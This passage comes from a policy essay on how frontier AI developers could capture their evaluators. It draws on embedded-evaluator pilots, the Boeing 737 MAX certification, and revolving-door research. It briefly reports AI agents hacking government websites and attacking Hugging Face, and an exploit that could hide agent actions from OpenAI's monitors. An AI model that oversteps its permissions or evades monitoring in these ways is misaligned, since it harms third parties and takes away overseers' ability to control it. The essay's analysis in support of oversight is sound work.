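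Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, welcomes the pilots but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, because assessors face restrictions that employees would not. They have a list of approved colleagues and, as one critic told Boise State Public Radio, no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

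The terms have already improved in one respect, since Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions weaken their conclusions. In an earlier pilot, which ran for three weeks in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

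### Government testers

A government body that tests AI models does not automatically have a right to access them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines models that developers submit voluntarily, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Britain's AI Security Institute also works through agreements with developers, and OpenAI describes such agreements as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A developer can decline to sign one, and if the arrangement is purely voluntary, it can later stop submitting models without breaking any law.

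The developer also has a good deal of control over timing. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) name the American and British institutes among the outside testers of its o3 model. The testers received early checkpoints and final release candidates. Early checkpoints give them more time, but the results may not hold for the finished model. Final candidates are closer to what the public will use, but testers get them when the company is eager to launch. Unless an agreement fixes a minimum testing period, the developer sets the testers' deadline by choosing when to hand over a model.

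OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. The company therefore chooses which findings appear in them. A government institute can publish its own report, but it cannot freely describe everything it saw if it received the model in confidence.

Governments can put pressure on developers in ways that a nonprofit cannot. The export restrictions imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 showed how much a federal decision can hurt a developer, so a company might be more reluctant to refuse CAISI than to refuse METR. But CAISI's testers do not control those restrictions, and their political superiors may have other reasons to favour the company.

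Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, said in September that the companies were promising to choose their own evaluators and set the terms, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. Stosz now works for Transluce, which has since accepted a place in OpenAI's pilot, so his employer benefits from the system he described. His remark fits Anthropic less well because the company drafted the AEGIS Act, which would put a registry of evaluators in the Commerce Department.

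### Whether developers punish severe reports

The public record suggests that developers do not regularly shut out their critics, since some of the most critical evaluators have kept or gained access. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and seven months later Anthropic gave METR its deepest access. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that an exploit could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from OpenAI's monitors, and OpenAI announced its next agreement with METR less than a month later. Transluce, which revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, also got a pilot.

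These cases suggest that developers don't exclude evaluators for every criticism, but they involve findings that a developer can use. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A finding that a model was too dangerous to keep training would be much less welcome, particularly if an authority could act on it. The record also omits evaluators whom the developers never invited and criticisms that were removed from drafts.

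Some researchers fear retaliation. More than 200 have signed an open letter asking for independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from sanctions by the companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The letter does not prove that companies retaliate, but in the inequality above, the evaluator's belief about d determines what it writes.

There is more evidence of developers controlling what evaluators publish than of developers excluding them. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers said the main findings did not change, but a legislator who reads the summary may respond to its tone as much as to its findings. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*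 reports that Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A developer with such a contract can prevent the publication of a damaging fact without threatening to end the relationship.

Evaluators have some bargaining power because a developer that wants to reassure the public needs a credible outsider to examine it. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, and a week later the company announced that METR could publish without a veto. Anthropic disputes that the account of its position on 5 October describes all of its discussions. But Amodei had already said publicly that evaluators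 should publish "without editorial control", and it would have been awkward for Anthropic if METR had left the talks. If Bernstein's theory holds here, METR may find it harder to get such terms once the public loses interest.

### Too little information, or too much

A company can also weaken oversight by supplying far more information than anyone can use. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture". She was writing about American rulemaking, particularly on the environment, where an agency that overlooks an important comment risks losing in court. Companies therefore have good reason to submit as much as they can. Officials spend their time working through the material, and public-interest groups that lack the resources to keep up drop out of the process.

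The FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit for a hearing and ruling on a provisional order could leave too little time to review a developer's filings. If a developer filed 100,000 pages of test results and technical argument on the first day, about eleven people, each reading 300 pages a day, would need all 30 days to read them once. The Secretary could limit how much the developer files, but a court might later question whether that restriction was fair.

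METR's team at Anthropic faces a version of the same problem, although nobody has suggested that Anthropic is flooding it on purpose. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag. He argues that employee-level access also means having as much to read as an employee, from incident reports to training documents. Six people who must also design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up. He adds that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them.

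Software can do some of the reading. Transluce makes a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and its agreement with OpenAI lets it use some of its own tooling. Such tools should help most with transcripts, which are numerous and similar in form. They help less with noticing that an important document is missing, or that two teams inside the company disagree about what a result means.

Even Krell would rather have the placement than not, and a small team can do a lot if it, rather than the developer, chooses which runs to examine. Suppose it can examine a tenth of a company's training runs, picked at random. If 20 runs contain a serious fault, the team has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one run does, the chance is 10%. A small team is therefore likely to detect a widespread bad practice but likely to miss a single dangerous run. If the developer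 picks the runs, either chance could be zero.

Two researchers found the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. If they had found none, their report would have revealed little about the parts of the system they never reached. Limited access is therefore better than none for finding grounds for a halt, but it becomes dangerous if officials treat the absence of bad news as clearance for a model. METR has itself warned against reading too much into its work, writing in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

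### What a legal right of access would change

A statute could end most of the bargaining. The FRONTIER Act's rule on unredacted materials would prohibit a very large developer from responding to a severe report by withholding the next model's test results, or from insisting on exclusions like those Anthropic and OpenAI have negotiated. Verifiers would still have to worry about whether the developer would hire them again, but they would not have to soften their reports to see the evidence.

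The right would do less to help an authority understand what it received. OpenAI points out that a modern model's performance also depends on its "harness", the software that gives it tools, keeps track of information and lets it recover from mistakes. An authority that ran a model with a poor harness could conclude that the model was harmless when the developer's engineers knew otherwise. The people best able to build a good harness usually work for the developer.

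METR had a similar difficulty in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw unredacted internal material, but it also asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions METR's assessment depended on, and it could not publish the answers at the time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which covered a later Anthropic report, noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. It did not consider whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out. Readers of both reviews had to trust the company on some points and METR on others.

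A law can reduce this reliance by punishing false answers and protecting employees who speak to the authority in private. METR proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced the placement. The authority could also hire its own engineers and buy enough computing power to repeat the developer's tests, though it would have to compete for those engineers with the companies it regulates. It would also need the power to order tests, because a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to run one, and even access to every document would not reveal the results of a test that was never run.

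## Letting the company inspect itself, as the FAA did with Boeing

An authority that cannot hire enough engineers can let the company's own engineers do the inspecting. The FAA has worked this way for more than 50 years. In June 2026, Amodei chose the FAA as his template for AI regulation. He reasoned that frontier models, like aircraft, are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He would require every model above a threshold of computing power to be tested in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks.

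Amodei proposes that testers work for a government agency "similar to the FAA", or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would not certify their own models. But the FAA leaves most certification work to the manufacturers' employees. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data that the Transportation Department's inspector general published in 2020. If Congress copied the FAA's actual practice, developers would have far more control than Amodei's essay suggests.

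The best-documented failure of this arrangement is Boeing's 737 MAX. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using some 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews and information from whistleblowers. But the staff worked for one party, and they examined delegation only at Boeing.

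### How the FAA delegates

Delegation means letting a regulated company's own employees carry out inspections or approvals on the regulator's behalf. Federal law permits the FAA to do this, and since 2005 its main programme for companies has been Organization Designation Authorization. Under this programme, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit whose members act for the FAA. While Boeing was seeking approval for the MAX, the members of its unit were called authorised representatives. They were Boeing employees, but they had a duty to represent the FAA when doing this work.

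Authorised representatives inspect and test aircraft, engines and components, and can determine that they meet the FAA's requirements. The FAA decides which tasks to delegate and keeps the final approval of a design, called the type certificate. Before issuing one, it should review the representatives' work in proportion to the risk. The programme was meant to delegate work on well-understood, non-critical or low-risk designs so that the FAA's own specialists could concentrate on anything safety-critical or new.

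There are good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any official can, the FAA's staff is limited, and regulators in other countries do the same. The safety record also doesn't suggest that delegation usually ends badly, since American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while making more than 10 million flights a year. The committee's staff reply that this success made both Boeing and the FAA complacent, and that people came to equate compliance with safety.

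In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%). Several investigations, including the committee's, concluded that the FAA had handed over work it should have kept. Some increase could still be innocent, since a task may look less risky once everyone understands the design.

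### What people at Boeing knew

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure from Airbus's new A320neo. It put larger engines on an aircraft family the FAA had first certified in 1967, and their size and position caused stability problems in some flight conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

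Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines included a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement could cost Boeing at least $200 million on Southwest's orders alone.

In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with this. The committee's staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA.

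In 2015 a representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that gave the software more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

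Boeing did not redo its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. So some of the information the FAA lacked had not reached the project's leadership either. In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

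More than two years before the first crash, a person acting for the FAA identified the problem that would bring down both aircraft. An outside inspector might well have missed it. Delegation failed because the warning then stayed inside the company.

At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test, and investigators found no sign that any of them told the FAA. If each had independently had a 50% chance of telling the FAA, the chance of all four staying silent would have been about 6%. Their silence more likely had a common cause, possibly that no rule required disclosure. Boeing gave this reason for not sharing the documents that recorded the test.

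Another possible explanation is fear of the employer. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show why these four said nothing. Its results could also overstate or understate the problem, since people with a grievance may be more likely to respond and frightened people may be less candid with their employer.

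### Two crashes and a late halt

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing and the FAA issued advisories within days, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it.

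The FAA had still not grounded the MAX on 10 March 2019, when another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

Between the two crashes, FAA staff estimated in an analysis dated 3 December 2018 that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths. The estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years and took account of the emergency instructions the FAA had already given pilots. A review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office considered the analysis on 11 December. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which it expected Boeing to finish by July 2019.

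Put that way, the decision sounds indefensible, but the FAA was not choosing between a grounding and 15 crashes. It intended to have the software fixed, so the risk that mattered was the risk during the wait, when the fleet was still small. The FAA's own numbers give a rough figure. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 × 30, or 144,000, aircraft-years is one crash per 9,600. By March 2019 there were 387 aircraft, and flying 387 aircraft for eight months amounts to 258 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes before the fix was therefore

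258 / 9,600 ≈ 0.027

or about a 3% chance of one. If only half of the 4,800 aircraft would be in service in an average year, the chance rises to about 5%. The committee's staff translate the estimate into one fatal crash every two years, which is correct as an average over the fleet's life but overstates the risk in its first months.

A 3% chance of losing an airliner is high by the standards of modern aviation, but an official could accept it in good faith to avoid grounding hundreds of new aircraft. However, the 3% depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired. The expected number of crashes rises in proportion to that rate. If one pilot in ten would fail, the expected number is 0.27, which means roughly a one-in-four chance of a crash before July.

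There was already reason to doubt the assumption. MCAS had also misfired on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and that crew regained control after a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them what to do. One of the two crews that faced the fault had therefore crashed. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of at least one failure in two flights would be only 2%. The sample is tiny, and nobody would have done the analysis without the crash, but this was enough reason to try a more pessimistic figure. Boeing's simulator test was another reason, but there is no record that the FAA had the results.

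The estimate may never have reached the people who could have acted on it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators a year later that he was not familiar with its details. The FAA has refused to tell the committee which senior officials knew about it. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues still described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

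The design's apparent compliance with the rules gave Boeing and the FAA a further reason not to act. On 17 December 2018 Boeing showed the FAA a review of how it had developed MCAS. Boeing acknowledged that it had not analysed false data from a single sensor and had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign, but concluded that neither omission broke an FAA rule. FAA staff reached the same conclusion early the next year. They may have been right, which is a serious problem for using the law to judge whether a regulator has served the public, since two crashes followed from a design that Boeing and the FAA both considered compliant.

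### How much of this was capture?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributes the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". Under Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, the case for capture is much stronger for the FAA's certification of the aircraft than for its failure to ground it.

Boeing's employees put their intent in writing. The record of the June 2013 meeting shows that they chose a description of MCAS to avoid scrutiny and cost. In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that the company would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. The FAA's own policy of reviewing new and safety-critical designs itself provides a standard for judging the public interest. The FAA didn't apply that policy to MCAS because neither it nor Boeing classified the software as safety-critical.

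However, much of this was concealment. That can still be capture, but it needs a different remedy, because replacing biased officials would not recover a missing test result.

There is some evidence that FAA managers also favoured Boeing knowingly. They overruled their own specialists on rudder cable protection for the MAX and lightning protection for Boeing's 787. Managers sometimes have good reason to overrule specialists, but in a draft survey of FAA staff from February 2020, 56% of those in the aircraft certification service believed there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it was affecting safety. They answered after two crashes and months of criticism, which may have coloured their views of earlier years.

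The FAA did sometimes resist Boeing. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, and it settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. These sums were small compared with Boeing's gross profits, which exceeded $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations. The settlement also barred the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit from advocating for the company, so the FAA knew about the conflict of interest before it certified the MAX. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA had not imposed the additional penalties.

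The evidence that Boeing influenced the decision not to ground the MAX is weak. The executive in charge of Boeing's delegated unit emailed Bahrami in January 2019 to ask for a call about Lion Air. They arranged one for the next day, but investigators could not establish whether it took place, and Bahrami said he remembered no conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the crashes. He also said that the single sensor, the unassessed redesign and the other discoveries had not alarmed him, because the flight deck was designed to rely on pilots to intervene. Boeing held the same view, but Bahrami's testimony does not show whether he took it from the industry or reached it on his own.

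Limited resources also explain part of the failure. An inspector general's audit in October 2015 had already concluded that the FAA lacked an effective staffing model and a risk-based process for overseeing delegation. FAA offices also failed to share what they knew about MCAS with one another. An agency that delegates work because it is short of staff also lacks the staff to check that work.

Congress had also encouraged delegation. A law that took effect in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, required the FAA to fully delegate the functions in a company's approved manual unless it found a safety reason to withhold some. The law came too late to affect the MAX's certification, but it shows that elected politicians wanted what the industry wanted, as Carrigan found with the offshore drilling regulator.

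Boeing's concealment probably accounts for most of what the FAA did not know in 2017, and weak staffing probably explains why the FAA did not find out. Neither excuses its failure to ground the aircraft in the months after the first crash, when it had the power to do so and knew about the single sensor, the redesign and the missing analysis.

### The repairs

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can operate important flight controls without a pilot's command, which would have covered MCAS. The FAA must approve the people who join a company's delegated unit, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with them. For critical design features, the FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it lets the manufacturer's unit decide whether the design complies.

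These provisions match the failures closely, but the unit's members still work for the company. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and furlough decisions.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Accident investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to make a repair and that somebody had refitted it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The accident shows that the FAA still did not have good control over Boeing's factories. Because it was a failure of production, it is little evidence of whether the 2020 law improved the approval of designs.

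The FAA responded much faster this time. It grounded 171 aircraft the next day and then capped MAX production at 38 a month. After 346 deaths in the earlier crashes, officials would have found it much harder to justify a delay than to justify acting.

The FAA has since restored some of Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which clear each finished aircraft to fly. It had withdrawn that authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The next month it raised the production limit to 42. Alternating weeks is a sensible design because the FAA can compare the defects its own inspectors find with those Boeing's employees find. If Boeing's employees consistently find fewer, the FAA has reason to investigate.

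### What counts as delegation in AI

Frontier developers already test their own models and publish some of the results. This becomes delegation when an authority accepts the results in place of its own judgement. Suppose a developer's safety team reports that a new model falls below the trigger threshold for a halt, and the authority takes no further action. The team then has the same role as Boeing's authorised representatives, whatever its title. Its members may be conscientious and better informed than anyone in government, but the company decides their pay and promotion, and it loses billions if they find that the model reaches the threshold.

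METR's team at Anthropic is in a different position because Anthropic does not employ its members and so cannot deny them a promotion. A contractor whom the developer chooses and pays falls between METR's team and the developer's own employees. The developer cannot discipline the contractor's staff directly, but it can hire another contractor, and their managers know that. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be in this middle position, as would the evaluators in Anthropic's AEGIS draft if developers paid them.

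Having the inspectors work for someone other than Boeing would not have solved everything that went wrong with the MAX. An outsider who found the ten-second test result would still have needed a reason to report it. A duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act would not have required a report, because it covers only imminent catastrophic risks, and the test result was one worrying fact among many, long before anyone could have called a crash imminent. An authority would need to receive such facts routinely, including those the company's own experts have discounted.

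A pause authority would also have to decide for itself what counts as a new model. Boeing reduced scrutiny of MCAS by presenting it as an extension of an old system, on an aircraft that was officially a variant of a 1960s design. The FAA's review therefore concentrated on the changes and the parts they affected. A developer could present a new model as an update of one the authority had already cleared, or add tools and computing time to a cleared model until it could do much more. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after changing MCAS, which suggests that a clearance should lapse when the developer substantially changes the model.

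An AI authority that followed the FAA's principle of delegating only what is well understood could delegate little. Aircraft engineers have decades of accident data and broadly agree about why wings and engines fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a frontier model might deceive its overseers or help to build its successor. A developer's staff could reasonably handle routine checks, such as confirming that they had run a standard test correctly. But judging whether a model is safe enough to continue training is the kind of task the FAA was meant to keep for itself.

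Amodei treats the comparison with aircraft as temporary because he thinks the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear materials, and would then need stricter rules. Even now, the comparison leaves out a protection that passengers had in March 2019, when other governments could ground the MAX without waiting for the FAA, and several did. A foreign government could keep an American model out of its own market, but it could not order the developer to stop training the model or using it internally. Under the AEGIS draft, no other American agency could order this either if the Commerce Department chose to wait.

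## Careers, the revolving door and a shared outlook

Boeing's authorised representatives depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. A pause authority's own staff would not depend on a developer in this way, but some will have worked for one and others will hope to. This movement of staff between a regulator or evaluator and the companies it judges is called the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to please it, while one who used to work there may sincerely share its view of what is safe. Officials with no such career ties can also adopt that view through daily contact with the company's staff, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. These problems need different remedies. For example, a ban on joining a developer after leaving the authority would not address sympathies that officials brought with them.

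### Favours to a future employer

The best evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same ZIP code, where they might have hoped to work.

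The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that they were worse than average. This is evidence against an innocent explanation for the leniency, that examiners admire firms that file good applications and later choose to work for them. Examiners were also most lenient in years when firms were hiring. They could not easily have picked out the strong applications, because the office assigns work within each specialist unit more or less at random.

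Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern as an explicit bargain. It helped that supervisors mostly rubber-stamped the examiners' decisions. An order to halt a frontier model would get far more scrutiny than a patent decision, but a decision to grant a developer extra time or skip an inspection might not.

Credit analysts have shown a similar bias. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings of analysts who later joined a company they rated with those of benchmark agencies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left, but showed no sign of inflating anyone else's. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. A bias of that size would rarely change a halt decision unless the case was close.

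The hope of a better job can also make people work harder. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts from the rating agency Moody's, and that analysts became more accurate as their chances of a bank job rose. On average, they rated future employers no differently from other companies. But ProMarket reports that analysts became less accurate at rating their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's.

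At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, the prospect of private work was associated with tougher enforcement. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation. About 31% of them left for private law firms, and those who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had won tougher results. Compared with lawyers whose future firm ranked at the median for this specialisation, those whose future firm ranked at the 75th percentile had cases with 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include SEC charges against the chief executive. The main exceptions were lawyers bound for specialist firms who worked in Washington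 or whose new firm had many SEC alumni, as their enforcement was weaker on some measures.

The study covers only cases that the SEC filed, so a lawyer who persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation would not appear in the data. That kind of inaction is the main worry with a pause authority. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made a similar objection when he told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before investigations reached litigation.

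Much of the difference between patent examiners and SEC lawyers probably comes from who hires them later. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gains by hiring a formidable prosecutor, and it did not pay the damages that the prosecutor won. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its applications. A frontier developer is more like the patent firm because it would bear the cost of a halt itself. But it also needs people who can find flaws in its models, so exposing a weak monitoring system might improve an evaluator's chances of a job there, while recommending a halt that cost the company billions probably would not.

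A job can also be a much cheaper favour than Laffont and Tirole's model assumes. A developer that hires a competent evaluator gets useful work for the salary, so the favour may cost it almost nothing.

### Officials who want to avoid a row

An official with no interest in working for a developer may still want to avoid a public fight with it. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) models regulators who want to do a good job but also care what colleagues and future employers think of them. A regulator must choose between a tough decision and a generous one without being certain which is right. The company knows which is right, and it announces that it will publicise mistaken tough decisions but stays silent about mistaken generous ones.

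Able regulators welcome the chance to show that their tough decisions are correct. Less able ones sometimes make generous decisions against their own evidence because nobody will hear about a generous mistake. They cannot do this every time, because observers would then treat any tough decision as proof of ability, and even less able regulators would want to make one. On average, though, regulators are still too generous.

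A simplified version shows why uncertainty matters so much. Suppose an official's evidence favours a halt and is right with probability θ. The official values a correct decision at W and suffers a loss of D if the company exposes a mistaken halt. Ordering the halt is worth θW − (1 − θ)D to the official, while doing nothing is worth (1 − θ)W. The official therefore orders the halt only if

(2θ − 1)W > (1 − θ)D

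If the evidence is 90% reliable, the official orders the halt unless D is more than eight times W. If it is only 60% reliable, the official does not order the halt once D exceeds half of W. Evidence about whether a frontier model will cause a catastrophe is probably closer to 60% reliable than 90%, so even a modest fear of criticism could prevent a justified halt.

Leaver tested the theory on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, a commission can open a review and cut its prices. If utilities were buying influence, they would gain more from influencing commissioners with longer terms, so those commissioners should open fewer such reviews. If commissioners feared complaints, those with longer terms should open more, because they would have less reason to worry about their next job. The results favoured the second explanation. When costs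 were lowest, moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points. Each extra year in term length was also associated with a saving of roughly $20 a year for the average household. The published version of the paper, Leaver (2009), also rejects the capture hypothesis. But the law had by then largely closed the route from the commissions into the industry, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when that route is open.

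The model assumes that a company can prove the regulator wrong. A developer could rarely prove that a halted AI system would have been harmless, although it could point to a similar system that a rival had released without trouble. Fear of criticism can also make officials stricter, as it may have when the FAA quickly grounded the MAX 9 in 2024. A pause authority might likewise be too lenient until the first disaster, then too strict for some time.

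### Sympathy and cultural capture

The evidence that former industry employees make lenient regulators is weaker. deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, they found no systematic difference in enforcement.

*I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) surveyed supervisors at the two agencies that oversee the Dutch financial sector. Supervisors with longer careers in the industry identified more with it. For example, they were more likely to agree that criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult. Those who identified more with the sector also reported doing their jobs less well. But the survey measured performance by asking supervisors how their boss would rate them, and the answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with their formal evaluations. Poor performance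 also doesn't necessarily mean that a supervisor favoured a bank.

The survey found that among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession, those who also identified with the industry did not perform worse. An authority might therefore be able to hire from developers with less risk of capture if it gave its staff respected careers and professional standards of their own.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tries to explain how officials without industry backgrounds come to think like the industry. They trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and adopt the views of people in their social networks. Even arbitrary status can affect behaviour. In one experiment he describes, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other participants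 then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person told him, and then named their employer, a bank regulator.

This kind of influence is hard to prove because officials can form the same beliefs by weighing the arguments, as Kwak fully concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Researchers have not settled on a description of it either. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a review of 39 studies, identified seven descriptions and ten mechanisms, and proposed 33 behavioural indicators for future studies to use. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, cultural capture also counts as capture only if the industry intends it. Kwak accepts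 this, but argues that guarding only against financial self-interest would leave other routes of influence open.

Frontier AI has most of the conditions he describes. Developers have money and intellectual prestige, and their researchers often share a training and a vocabulary with the people who evaluate them. The office space and collegial treatment that METR's team gets at Anthropic help it gather information, and nothing suggests that Anthropic offers them for any other reason. But they could also lead evaluators to see the company's assumptions as common sense.

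### Resident examiners at the New York Fed

Bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, and Anthropic and Amodei cite them as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The record of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York shows how the arrangement can go wrong. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, commissioned a review from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School. Beim (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that Dudley's request came in late spring, for a project on systemic risk.

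Beim's report found that supervisors had paid "excessive deference" to banks, which made them less aggressive in finding and following up on problems. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Common Dreams (2014), managers used consensus decisions and layers of vetting to weaken findings, and examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. One supervisor told Beim's team of seeing capture set in "within three weeks on the job" (CU Times, 2014).

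Some of the people Beim's team interviewed blamed the deference on a lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence among the managers who dealt with the banks. Examiners may also fear contradicting their superiors even in an organisation that no industry has captured. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the report is good evidence of weak supervision but poor evidence that the banks intended it.

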